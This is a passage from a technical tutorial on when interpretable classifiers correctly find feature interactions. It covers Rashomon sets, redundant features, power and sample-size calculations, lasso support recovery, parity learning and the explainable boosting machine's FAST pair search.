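The same pattern appeared on real data. Across 28 public data sets, naive Bayes was more accurate than the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 19. The average dependence between features within a class explained only 4% of the variation in the accuracy difference. Dependent features need not interact, even when one is a copy of the other. But an interaction on the log-odds scale requires dependence within at least one class, so these results show that good accuracy is weak evidence against an interaction.

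With small samples, a model without interactions can even be more accurate than one with them. Domingos and Pazzani generated artificial problems from sets of rules that averaged eight conditions each, so the features mattered mostly in combination. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5 with up to 1,000 training examples. With unlimited data, naive Bayes's error would have stayed at 30–35% while C4.5's fell to zero. Anyone choosing by accuracy at 1,000 examples would have picked the model that could not represent the rules.

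### When a missing interaction lowers accuracy

Suppose instead that the side effect has a probability of 0.8 in patients who take exactly one of the two drugs and 0.2 in patients who take neither or both. This is an exclusive-or pattern. The average risk is 0.5 with or without drug A, and likewise for drug B, so the best additive logistic model gives every patient a probability of 0.5. Its accuracy is 50%, compared with an optimum of 80%.

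No additive score can label all four groups correctly. The scores for drug A alone and drug B alone would have to be above the threshold, and the scores for neither drug and both drugs below it. But in an additive model, the first two scores have the same sum as the last two. An additive rule can therefore label at most three groups correctly, which gives an accuracy of 65%.

Domingos and Pazzani tested naive Bayes on a noise-free exclusive-or of two features, mixed with six irrelevant ones. After 128 training examples its accuracy was 46.1%. When they joined the two relevant features into a single feature with four values, accuracy rose to 100%.

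This population differs from the running example in a way related to the removable interactions of Berrington de González and Cox. When an interaction is removable, some increasing function g makes g(η(x)) a sum of one-feature functions. The rule "predict 1 when g(η(x)) > g(0.5)" is then additive and gives every case its optimal label. An additive rule can therefore reach the optimal accuracy however large the removable interaction is on the log-odds scale. With two yes/no features, an additive rule can produce 14 of the 16 possible sets of labels, all except exclusive-or and its opposite.

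Logistic regression may still miss an accurate additive rule because it minimises log loss. For instance, suppose the probability of the positive class is 0.45 for patients on neither drug, 0.95 for those on either drug alone and 0.55 for those on both. The rule "x1 or x2" is optimal, with an accuracy of 75%. The best additive logistic fit gives patients on neither drug a probability of 0.67, so it predicts the positive class for them and accuracy falls to 72.5%.

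If the true log-odds are additive, a sufficiently flexible additive model will approach the optimal accuracy as its training sample grows. So if a model with interactions remains clearly more accurate on large samples, the data must contain an interaction. Equal accuracy does not rule one out, because the difference in accuracy depends on how many cases have class probabilities that the interaction moves across one half, and on how far from one half those probabilities end up. A strong interaction confined to a rare group may therefore barely affect accuracy.

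### Redundant features

Even a correct set of probabilities does not always identify the interacting features. Suppose x3 is an exact copy of x2. Then

c·x1·x2 + d·x1·x3 = (c + d)·x1·x2

for every patient. In the running example, the data determine only that c + d = −1.35. One model can attribute the whole interaction to drug A and x2, and another can attribute it to drug A and x3. A third can have c = 1 and d = −2.35, two interactions of opposite sign. All three give identical probabilities, so log loss cannot separate them either.

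Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, prove a more general result for neural networks that forecast time series. Their model multiplies each source variable's contribution by "gates", which are positive functions of other variables. A gate that varies represents an interaction because its variable changes the source's effect. Suppose two gate variables always satisfy xℓ = α·xk in the data, and their gates are proportional to exp(a·xk) and exp(b·xℓ). The product of the gates is then proportional to exp((a + αb)·xk), so any other pair of coefficients with the same a + αb fits every observation equally well. Requiring each gate to average 1 does not remove this ambiguity.

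The models differ only for combinations of values that never occur in the data. Kuskova and colleagues conclude that collinearity of this kind leaves the correct interaction undefined, so a larger sample from the same population cannot help. The number of interacting features can be ambiguous too. In their example, the three-way product x1·x2·x3 becomes the two-way function x1²·x2 when x3 always equals x1.

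Exact copies of a feature are easy to find and delete, but near-duplicates are harder because there may be a good reason to include both features. Suppose x2 still records whether the patient takes drug B, but a new x3 replaces the record-number feature of the previous section and is 1 if a pharmacy has dispensed drug B to the patient. x3 equals x2 in 98% of rows, and the mismatches are equally common in both directions and in patients with and without drug A. The side effect depends only on x1 and x2.

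A model could have the true main effects of x1 and x2 but attribute the interaction of −1.35 to x1 and x3. Its probabilities would be exactly right in the 98% of rows where x2 and x3 agree. The table shows the other 2%.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Share of patients | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
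| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Only the mismatched rows can distinguish an x1–x2 interaction from an x1–x3 interaction, and a sample of 200 patients contains an average of 4 such rows. Half of the mismatched patients do not take drug A, so they help estimate the main effects but do not test the interaction directly. About 13% of samples of this size contain no patient for whom this model and the true one differ.

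The model's accuracy is 67.4%, 0.1 points below the optimum, and its log loss is 0.002 nats above the optimum. Leaving out the interaction altogether raises log loss by six times as much. It is therefore much easier to establish that drug A interacts with something than which of the two records it interacts with. A sample of 10,000 patients would have about 200 mismatched rows, so in this case a larger sample is eventually enough to identify the correct record.

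Experiments show the same difficulty before features become exact copies. Kuskova and colleagues simulated 25,000 time steps with a known interaction structure and varied the correlation between the two gate variables. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, none of ten runs recovered the correct structure. A correct structure still exists at 0.99, but 25,000 steps were too few for their method to find it. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found that correlation could cause part of an interaction to appear as main effects, and that larger samples made the plotted effects of features more reproducible.

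An unstable interaction may look convincing in any single model. Kuskova and colleagues modelled the volatility of eight stock-market indices, with correlations between indices as high as 0.94. Within a fitted model, the leading gate variable typically scored between 1.9 and 5.8 times as high as the second-highest. Yet two runs that differed only in their random starting point had the same leading variable just 44% of the time.

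### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many different models with about the same error the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his description of it as "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. Rudin and colleagues define the corresponding Rashomon set as

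R(F, f*, ε) = { f in F such that Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

where F is a class of models, f* is the best model or another reference model, and ε is the tolerance. They measure loss on the training data and advise a tolerance small enough to make no practical difference to predictions.

The contents of the set depend heavily on the loss. For logistic models of the running example with a product term, consider the loss over the whole population:

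| Loss | Tolerance ε | Interactions in the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 0 | any number |
| Log loss | 0.012 nats | −2.7 to 0 |
| Log loss | 0.003 nats | −2.0 to −0.7 |
| Log loss | 0 | −1.35 only |

A tolerance of 0.012 nats includes both the additive fit and a model whose interaction is twice the true size, even though it is small compared with a log loss of 0.614.

Some work defines the set so that these differences disappear. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) treat a model as the labels it gives to N records and compare its accuracy with that of the optimal classifier. By this definition, the additive fit and the true model are the same model. The definition suits their question of how much equally accurate models differ in fairness, but it would hide every wrong explanation in the table above. *Systemizing Multiplicity*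 (2025) uses a more flexible definition, in which two models exhibit multiplicity if they match on chosen measures of performance but differ on some other chosen measure. That other measure could be the size of an interaction.

Studies have found wide disagreement among the similarly accurate models in a Rashomon set. In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that the importance of an interaction can vary dramatically between these models, with examples from recidivism prediction and image classification. They also warn that a well-trained model may not preserve the true interactions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. In one data set with 20 features, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

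Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show the disagreement on a problem with a known answer. They generated 1,000 cases from a function that treats x1 and x2 identically, set the correlation between the two at 0.75, and trained five neural networks. All five predicted well, with test errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91. For a case in which x1 and x2 had the same value, four networks gave x2 more credit than x1 and the fifth did the reverse. The fifth had the second-lowest test error, so a majority vote would have discarded one of the best models and still produced an incorrect ranking.

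A Rashomon set can be large because the features are redundant, the sample is small, the tolerance is generous or the loss ignores the probabilities. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that adding redundant but useful features to a data set can enlarge the Rashomon set. A small Rashomon set does not prove that an explanation is correct. If F contains only additive models, they may all agree closely on an interaction of zero.

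### Which causes more data removes

| Cause of the wrong interaction | Effect of more training data | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance patterns in a small sample | Removes it | A simpler model may help |
| Near-duplicate features | Removes it slowly, through the rows where they differ | Collect more cases where they differ |
| Exact duplicates | None | Collect cases where they differ, or use outside knowledge |
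| No interaction term in the model | None | Use a model that has one |
| Choosing between models by accuracy | None when their labels are the same | Compare log loss |

The first cause accounts for much of the improvement in simulations with independent features. When Kuskova and colleagues made the source variables independent, their method recovered the full structure in none of five runs with 1,000 time steps, four of five with 5,000 and all five with 25,000. Their additive comparison model did not benefit in the same way from more data. At 100,000 steps, its squared error was still about 17 times that of the model with gates. Its errors on training and test data were almost equal, so overfitting was not the reason. The missing interactions were visible in the squared error here because the outcome was numeric and had little noise.

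Larger samples do not shrink a Rashomon set to a single model if the tolerance stays the same. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.012 nats admits interactions from −2.7 to 0 even when the training sample is the whole population. More data makes the comparison of losses more precise, which can justify a smaller tolerance. With a fixed tolerance and the definition used by Dai and colleagues, the number of models in the set grows exponentially with the number of records, and the average member's accuracy approaches the optimum minus the full tolerance.

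Models' explanations can also become more similar without becoming correct. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several types of well-performing model on increasing portions of five public data sets and compared their features' Shapley values. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the samples grew. These values scored single features, and the true explanations were unknown, so the convergence could not show whether the models had found the right interactions. Kuskova and colleagues point out that two runs can agree on a wrong answer, for example when the true interaction involves more features than the model allows.

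## Estimating how many examples an interaction needs

The sample size needed depends on the analyst's goal. In the running example, 400 patients are enough to give nearly every group its best label and usually enough to show that an interaction exists, but the interaction's size remains very uncertain. These results follow from the number of patients and the class probability in each of the four groups, so an analyst who can guess the probabilities can calculate the sample size needed before collecting data.

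### Exponential and square-root convergence

Suppose a classifier labels each group with the majority outcome among its training examples. Let m be the number of examples in a group and Δ the distance from its class probability to one half. For a wrong label, the observed share of positives must miss the class probability by at least Δ. McDiarmid's inequality, which *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states in full, limits the chance of such a miss for any quantity that no single example can change by much. One example changes a share by at most 1/m, and the inequality then becomes the Hoeffding bound:

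P(wrong label) ≤ exp(−2mΔ²)

Each additional example multiplies this bound by the same factor below 1, so the bound falls exponentially. If there are finitely many groups and none has a class probability of exactly one half, the average loss of accuracy falls exponentially too.

The single-drug groups are the hardest to label because their Δ is only 0.1. The table assumes that each group contains exactly a quarter of the patients and that a coin toss settles ties.

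| Patients | Hoeffding bound for a single-drug group | Actual chance of a wrong label there | Average accuracy lost (percentage points) | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 15% | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 37% | 7.8% | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 14% | 2.2% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 1,600 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003 | 0.22 |

Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 patients cuts the loss of accuracy by a factor of more than 6,000, but it cuts the standard error of the interaction only by a factor of 4. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the total number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Estimating the interaction to within 20% of its true size, with 95% confidence, takes about 4,100 patients, far more than are needed to get the labels right.

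The sign of the interaction behaves more like a label, because it also has only two possible values. With 100 patients, the estimated interaction has the wrong sign about 6% of the time, and with 400, about 0.1% of the time. The error rate falls this quickly only because the interaction is strong. If the interaction's size were 0.3 and the standard error stayed the same, the estimate would still have the wrong sign in a quarter of samples of 400 patients.

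A group may also need many examples before its label is reliable. With a class probability of 0.51, a group would need about 6,800 patients before the chance of a wrong label fell to 5%. But a wrong label there would lower accuracy within the group by only 2 percentage points.

### The standard error of the interaction

The share of positives among m examples has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, where p is the class probability. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. The variance of the estimated log-odds is therefore approximately

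[1/(p(1 − p))]² · p(1 − p)/m = 1/(m·p(1 − p))

The interaction adds and subtracts the log-odds of four separate groups, so its variance is the sum of their four variances. With n/4 patients in each group of the running example, this gives

variance ≈ (4/n)·(6.25 + 4.17 + 4.17 + 4.76) ≈ 77.4/n

The standard error is the square root, or 8.80/√n.

The term for each group also equals one over its expected number of positives plus one over its expected number of negatives. The variance of an interaction is thus a sum of eight reciprocals, and the smallest count contributes the most. In the study by Yang and colleagues, there were 928 reports of bleeding on the drug combination, so a simple four-group estimate has a standard error of at least 0.033, however many reports concern other treatments.

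Unequal groups increase the required sample size in the same way. If only 10% of patients took drug B, still independently of drug A, the variance would be about 202/n, and the analyst would need 2.6 times as many patients for the same precision.

### Power for a single pair

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect that exists. At the 5% level, a two-sided test detects an interaction when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true interaction must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. If δ is the size of the interaction, then

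n = 2.80² · 77.4/δ²

The interaction of −1.35 requires about 330 patients. A calculation from the log loss gives nearly the same figure, 327. Leaving out the interaction raises the log loss by 0.0120 nats per patient, and a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the models with and without the product term, has 80% power when 2n times this increase reaches about 7.85.

An interaction of magnitude 0.3 would need about 6,700 patients if the variance stayed at 77.4/n, but the variance depends on the class probabilities. If the probability for both drugs rises to 0.87 while the probabilities for neither drug and for one drug stay the same, the interaction is −0.3, the variance is 93.6/n, and about 8,200 patients are needed.

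The calculation assumes two yes/no features, groups of equal size and enough outcomes in each group for the normal approximation. With 330 patients, the group on neither drug contains about 17 patients with the side effect, which is enough for the approximation. A pair table for two numeric features with eight levels each has 64 cells and 49 independent interaction terms, so 330 examples would leave only about five per cell.

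### The 4 and 16 times rules

An interaction usually needs a larger sample than a main effect from the same study. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), derives the difference for N people divided equally among four groups, with outcomes that have a standard deviation of σ within each group. The main effect compares two halves of the sample, and the interaction compares two differences between quarters:

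standard error of the main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = √(4·σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. An interaction as large as the main effect needs 2² = 4 times the sample for the same power, and one half as large needs 4² = 16 times.

The multiple depends on how the effect varies between groups. In a 2023 follow-up with the same title, Gelman considers treatments with an average effect of 20.

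| Effect in group a | Effect in group b | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

Gelman considers the first row a reasonable default but acknowledges that it is an assumption about the subject matter. Readers of both posts questioned it because no general law makes interactions half the size of main effects. The doubling of the standard error follows from algebra, but only when "main effect" means the average over both groups. With features coded 0 and 1, a main-effect coefficient describes the baseline group alone. It is estimated from half the data, so its standard error is √2 times that of the average effect. An interaction as large as this coefficient then needs only twice the sample.

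In the running example, drug A raises the log-odds by 1.12 on average, and the estimate of this main effect has a quarter of the variance of the interaction estimate. About 120 patients give 80% power to detect the main effect. An interaction of the same size would need 4 times as many patients, but the interaction here, −1.35, is larger in magnitude and needs only 2.7 times as many. An interaction half as large as the main effect, 0.56, would need about 1,900 patients.

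The research-methods blog Data Colada reaches similar conclusions from an experiment with two groups and 80% power to detect an effect. Suppose a second experiment adds a condition that eliminates this effect. With the same number of people per group, the second experiment has 51% power to detect the interaction. If the new condition reduces the effect by only 70%, each group must be four times as large to keep 80% power. Because the second experiment also has twice as many groups, the total rises from 100 people to 800.

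Small studies also exaggerate the interactions that reach significance. In Gelman's default case, a study with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for the interaction, and significant interaction estimates average more than three times the true value. An analyst with data on 330 patients would have the same problem if the true interaction were 0.3, because the standard error would be 0.48 and only estimates of at least 0.95 in either direction could be significant.

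Errors in the features further increase the number of examples needed, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the follow-up. If the records of each drug are wrong at random in 5% of cases, each main effect shrinks to 90% of its true size on the probability scale. The interaction shrinks to 81% because it involves both records. The required sample grows by about 23% for a main effect and 52% for the interaction.

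### Searching over many pairs

The 330-patient figure applies when the analyst has chosen the pair in advance. A learner that searches for interactions tests many pairs, and some that don't interact will appear to by chance. Ten features form 45 pairs. If only one pair truly interacts, testing all 45 at the 5% level produces about two false interactions on average. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and about 250 false interactions.

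The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of finding any false interaction to at most 5%. The table gives the number of patients needed for 80% power to detect one true interacting pair.

| Size of the interaction | One chosen pair | 10 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 1 | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
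| Standard errors from zero for 80% power | 2.80 | 4.10 | 5.26 | 6.17 |
| 1.35 | 330 | 710 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 0.56 | 1,900 | 4,200 | 6,900 | 9,400 |
| 0.30 | 6,700 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 33,000 |

These figures assume that the variance is always 77.4/n and that the extra features are independent of the drugs and unrelated to the side effect. Under these assumptions, the required sample size depends much less on the number of features than on the strength of the interaction. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the number of tests by 11,100 but the required sample size by only 2.3. The required sample size grows by a factor of 20 when the interaction falls from 1.35 to 0.30.

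The table also covers only one true pair. If the data contained five true pairs of equal strength and the tests were independent, a sample with 80% power for each pair would reveal all five only about a third of the time. Strict recovery, which means naming every true pair and no others, needs more patients than the table shows.

### Sample sizes for recovering a sparse set of terms

Statisticians call this problem support recovery. A model has p candidate terms, only s of which have non-zero coefficients, and the task is to find those s terms. A pairwise model with 100 features has 100 main effects and 4,950 products, so p is 5,050. In the running example, s is 3, with one term for each of the two drugs and one for their product.

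A standard method is the lasso, which minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty λ pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, located the sample size at which the lasso begins to find the right terms. For independent, normally distributed features and a numeric outcome, this threshold is

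n ≈ 2s·ln(p − s) + s + 1

As the problem grows, the chance of recovering all the terms with the correct signs tends to one above the threshold and to zero below it. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 candidate terms, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted threshold, and more steeply for larger problems.

With s = 3 and p = 5,050, the formula gives only 55 examples, far fewer than the 1,200 in the table. It applies when the coefficients are large compared with both the noise and the penalty, and when the outcome is numeric, which carries more information than a yes/no outcome. It also describes the limit of large s and requires normally distributed terms, which products of features are not. The formula is still useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows with the number of features. Doubling the features from 100 to 200 quadruples the number of candidate terms but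 adds only about eight examples.

For correlated features, Wainwright's guarantee holds only if the true terms do not predict any false term too closely. The number of examples it requires grows as 1/ε², where ε measures how far the features are from violating this condition. In the near-duplicate example of the previous section, ε would be 0.04, and the guarantee would require over a thousand times the usual number of examples. Fewer might be enough, because the guarantee gives only an upper limit on the number needed.

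The number of examples needed also depends on M, the smallest non-zero coefficient. *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) shows that when the noise has a variance of 1, no method, not even an exhaustive search, can reliably recover the correct set of s terms with fewer than a constant times ln(p/s)/M² examples. Halving the weakest coefficient quadruples this minimum, as in the power calculation. When only a small share of the candidates are real and M² shrinks in proportion to 1/s, the number of examples the lasso needs is within a constant factor of what the best possible method needs. When a fixed share of the candidates are real, an exhaustive search can succeed with far fewer examples than the lasso.

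Both results concern linear models with numeric outcomes. Neykov, Lin and Liu (2015, *Signed Support Recovery for Single Index Models in High-Dimensions*) obtained the same order of growth, s·ln(p − s), when the outcome depends on the weighted sum through an unknown function. But their proof requires a continuous outcome, so the result is only suggestive for classification.

A bound that does cover yes/no outcomes comes from Aksoylar and Saligrama (2014), in *Sparse Recovery with Linear and Nonlinear Observations*. They compare the information needed to name the relevant features with the information each example supplies. If K of D features are relevant, there are C(D, K) possible sets, and naming one takes log₂ C(D, K) bits. The number of examples must therefore satisfy

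n·I(X_S; Y) > log₂ C(D, K)

where I(X_S; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which the relevant features reduce uncertainty about the outcome of one example. In the running example it is 0.112 bits, which is the 0.078 nats of the previous section in other units. Picking out the two drugs from 100 features takes 12.3 bits and so at least 110 patients. Most of that information comes from the main effects, however. The bound concerns which features matter, and a learner could identify both drugs while still modelling them as additive.

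There is less theory for additive models with curves and pair functions. Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2018) report in *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* that results for random examples mostly describe the limit of very large samples, and that finite-sample bounds for identifying the interacting pairs were not known in general. Their own bounds apply when the learner can choose the inputs and observe the function there. Because the function's mixed second derivative is zero for any pair that does not interact, they can find the few pairs with a non-zero derivative by measuring how the slopes change between nearby points.

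When k of d features are relevant and each appears in at most ρ interacting pairs, one algorithm needs on the order of kρ·(log d)² exact observations. Random noise in the observations raises its bound to k⁵ρ⁵·(log d)³. Analysts can choose inputs when querying a black-box model or running an experiment, but a hospital analysing existing records has to accept the combinations that occurred.

Even when the inputs can be chosen freely, some minimum number of observations is needed. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) proves this with the same kind of counting argument as Aksoylar and Saligrama. For a function with s terms, each combining up to k of d yes/no features, the number of exact observations must be at least on the order of s·k·log(d/k)/log(s).

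### Why tuning for prediction keeps false terms

The lasso finds the right terms only with a suitable penalty λ. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data with each candidate λ, measures the prediction error on the rest, and keeps the λ with the smallest error. This λ works well for prediction but tends to let false terms into the model.

The same penalty shrinks the coefficients of true and false terms alike. A penalty large enough to remove every false term also shrinks the true terms' coefficients well below their real values, which makes the predictions less accurate. A smaller penalty leaves those coefficients more accurate but keeps some false terms, which do little harm because their coefficients are small.

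A simplified calculation shows how many false pairs the lasso keeps when its penalty is chosen to minimise expected prediction error. Suppose one of 45 pair terms is real and strong, the estimates of all 45 are independent with equal standard errors, and the lasso penalises only these terms. The lasso then removes any estimate whose magnitude is below a cutoff and moves the others towards zero by the cutoff amount. The best cutoff for prediction is 1.68 standard errors, at which the model keeps about four false pairs on average and has a 1.4% chance of keeping none. With 4,950 pairs, the best cutoff is 3.06 standard errors, and the model keeps about 11 false pairs on average.

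The expected number of false pairs does not depend on sample size, because a larger sample shrinks the best cutoff along with the standard errors. It also shrinks the false pairs' coefficients, so it would improve a measure based on coefficient size but not precision over pairs.

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) proves that the lasso can select the wrong predictors when its penalty, λ, is chosen to predict new data best. In the paper's example, the number of variables grows with the sample, and all the variables are independent except for one correlated pair. When the lasso with this λ is used to predict one member of the pair from all the other variables, the probability that it selects the wrong set of predictors tends to one. The paper also proves that a larger penalty can recover the correct set under suitable conditions,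 including a limit on how well the true predictors can stand in for the false ones.

Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, extended the result to more general correlations and finite samples, and proved that cross-validation approaches the λ that predicts best. In their simulations, cross-validation was among the first methods to find all the true connections as the sample grew, but it kept including false ones, and its average number of errors never reached zero. The extended Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each term in a model and does so more heavily when there are many candidates, needed larger samples to find all the true connections but was the first to approach or reach zero errors.

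The theorems cover linear models with normally distributed variables, though Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with other distributions. An analyst fitting an interpretable classifier may therefore need one penalty for predicting and a larger one for deciding which interactions to report.

### High-order interactions and parity

The number of examples is usually the main limit on finding interactions between pairs of features, because a computer can easily test all 4,950 pairs of 100 features. Interactions among more features can be much harder to find, even when the data contain enough information. The standard example is parity, where the outcome depends on the product of k features that are each −1 or +1, and so on whether an even or odd number of them are −1. With k = 2, this is the exclusive-or pattern.

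Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that when features are independent and balanced, a guessed set of features predicts a parity no better than chance unless the set is exactly right, so a learner that has found four of five relevant features has no indication that it is close.

In principle, a small sample can still identify the interacting features. There are about 8.25 trillion sets of five among 1,000 features, so identifying one takes about 43 bits. A noise-free label supplies at most one bit, so the minimum is 43 examples. If noise flips 20% of the labels, each supplies at most 0.278 bits, and the bound of Aksoylar and Saligrama rises to only 154 examples. But an exhaustive search would have to compare the data with every possible set.

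*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a shortcut that works when the labels have no noise. Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, for the unknown list of relevant features. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves the system quickly once there are about as many independent equations as features. The method fails with noisy labels because even one wrong label makes an equation false, and elimination spreads the error to the others.

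According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns a parity of k out of d features from noisy labels in time d^o(k), so the exponent of d grows in proportion to k in every known method. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that recovery is more tractable when few features are known to be relevant than in the general problem, where any number may be. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that noisy parity problems are hard.

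Many learning algorithms cannot use the noise-free shortcut either, because they work with averages over the examples. In the statistical query model, which describes such algorithms, each query returns the average of a bounded function of an example, accurate to within a fixed tolerance. Barak and colleagues report that learning a parity requires on the order of d^k such queries, whereas about k·log d examples are enough in principle. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a bounded function cannot correlate noticeably with many parities at once, so each query result rules out only a few of the possible sets.

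This limit also affects neural networks, which learn from average gradients. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises estimates of how many examples they need. One lower bound for statistical-query learners is on the order of d^(k−1), while other researchers conjecture that the best achievable number is about d^(k/2). For five features out of 1,000, ignoring constants, the first estimate is a trillion examples and the second is about 30 million. Larger networks can need fewer examples, but there is also a minimum width. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives a minimum number of effectively different neurons from the number of possible parities, C(d, k).

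Barak and colleagues trained several types of network on parities of k features out of d, where k ranged from two to four and d was 10, 20 or 30, with a fresh batch of examples at each step. All the main types learned the task in a number of steps that grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k. The error usually stayed near 50% for most of the training and then fell abruptly, although the networks' weights had been moving steadily towards the relevant features. An accuracy curve that stays flat as examples accumulate is therefore weak evidence that the features have no joint effect.

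Most interactions are easier to find than a parity because smaller subsets of their features are also correlated with the outcome. In the running example, each drug raises the average risk by 25 percentage points, so a learner that starts with single features would detect both drugs before searching for their interaction.

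## Choosing a classifier that can find the interaction

Two learning algorithms trained on the same 400 patients can produce different results about whether the drugs interact, because different kinds of interpretable classifiers search for combinations of features in different ways. Most use a quick rule to choose which combinations to examine rather than testing every one in full, and with a small sample that rule can choose the wrong ones. Some rules also exclude certain interactions no matter how many examples there are.

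### Pairwise additive models

Lou and colleagues begin with an ideal search. It fits the best additive model, finds the pair of features that explains most of the remaining error, adds that pair, refits the whole model and repeats. This is too slow with many features, so the explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses a cheaper version:

1. It fits the main effects by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. As Nori and colleagues describe it, the algorithm cycles through the features one at a time and keeps each correction so small that their order does not matter.
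2. It computes each case's residual, the outcome minus the prediction.
3. For each pair of features, a procedure called FAST places one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants. It predicts the mean residual in each quadrant and measures the squared error. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the best.
4. It ranks the pairs by this error and keeps the top K. The default is ten, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023).
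5. It fits a full pair function for each of the K pairs.

In the running example, the best additive model leaves an average residual of −0.071 for patients on neither drug or both, and +0.071 for patients on one. The four quadrant means capture this pattern exactly and reduce the squared error per patient, which is 0.2175, by 0.071², or 0.0050. An unrelated pair of yes/no features also reduces the error by chance, by about 0.2175/n on average. The table shows how often the drug pair would be among the ten pairs that FAST keeps if the main effects are correct and all the other features are irrelevant.

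| Patients | 10 features (45 pairs) | 100 features (4,950 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 6% |
| 200 | 83% | 18% |
| 400 | 97% | 49% |
| 800 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Because K is fixed and only one pair is real, at least nine of the ten listed pairs are false at every sample size. A pair's inclusion in the list is therefore not evidence that its features interact.

Errors in the main effects also produce false pairs. Suppose boosting stops too early and leaves an average residual of +0.05 among patients on drug A and −0.05 among the rest. The quadrant means fit this pattern as readily as they would fit an interaction, so every pair that includes drug A reduces the error by at least 0.0025 per patient. With 100 features and 1,600 patients, the drug pair would still rank first, but pairs of drug A with irrelevant features would usually fill the other nine places.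 Adding patients would not remove these pairs unless the estimate of the main effect also improved.

Correlated features cause a similar problem. In the formula log(x1²·x3) + x2·x3, only x2 and x3 interact, but Lou and colleagues note that if x1 closely tracks x3, the search may choose the pair x1 and x2 first. They expect this false pair to lose importance once the right pair enters and the model is refitted. A single ranking, with no refitting between choices, protects less against this error. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, add that when two interacting features are correlated, the main-effect stage fits part of the interaction, leaving less of it in the residuals for FAST to find.

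FAST can also miss an interaction because of the interaction's shape. Suppose two numeric features are independent and uniform, and the residual is +1 when both are in their middle half or both are outside it, and −1 otherwise. The best single cut on each feature captures only a ninth of this pattern's variance, so FAST needs about nine times as many examples to rank this pair as highly as a pair it can fit exactly. Hu and colleagues replace the four quadrants with small trees that fit curves, and alternate between fitting main effects and interactions until neither improves. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) found in simulations that FAST missed some true interactions, and that repeated fitting reduced false main effects from the first round almost to zero.

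The score used to rank pairs also matters. FAST ranks pairs by the absolute reduction in error, while a popular alternative, Friedman and Popescu's H², uses the interaction's share of the pair's joint effect. In the running example, this share is 15% on the log-odds scale because both drugs have large main effects. Two irrelevant features with fitted main effects of 0.02 each and an interaction of 0.03 would have a share of 53% and outrank the drugs. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) compared true and false pairs from the same simulation runs 353,744 times. Ranking by absolute size put the true pair first in 99.4% of comparisons, and H² put the false pair first in 7.5% of those.

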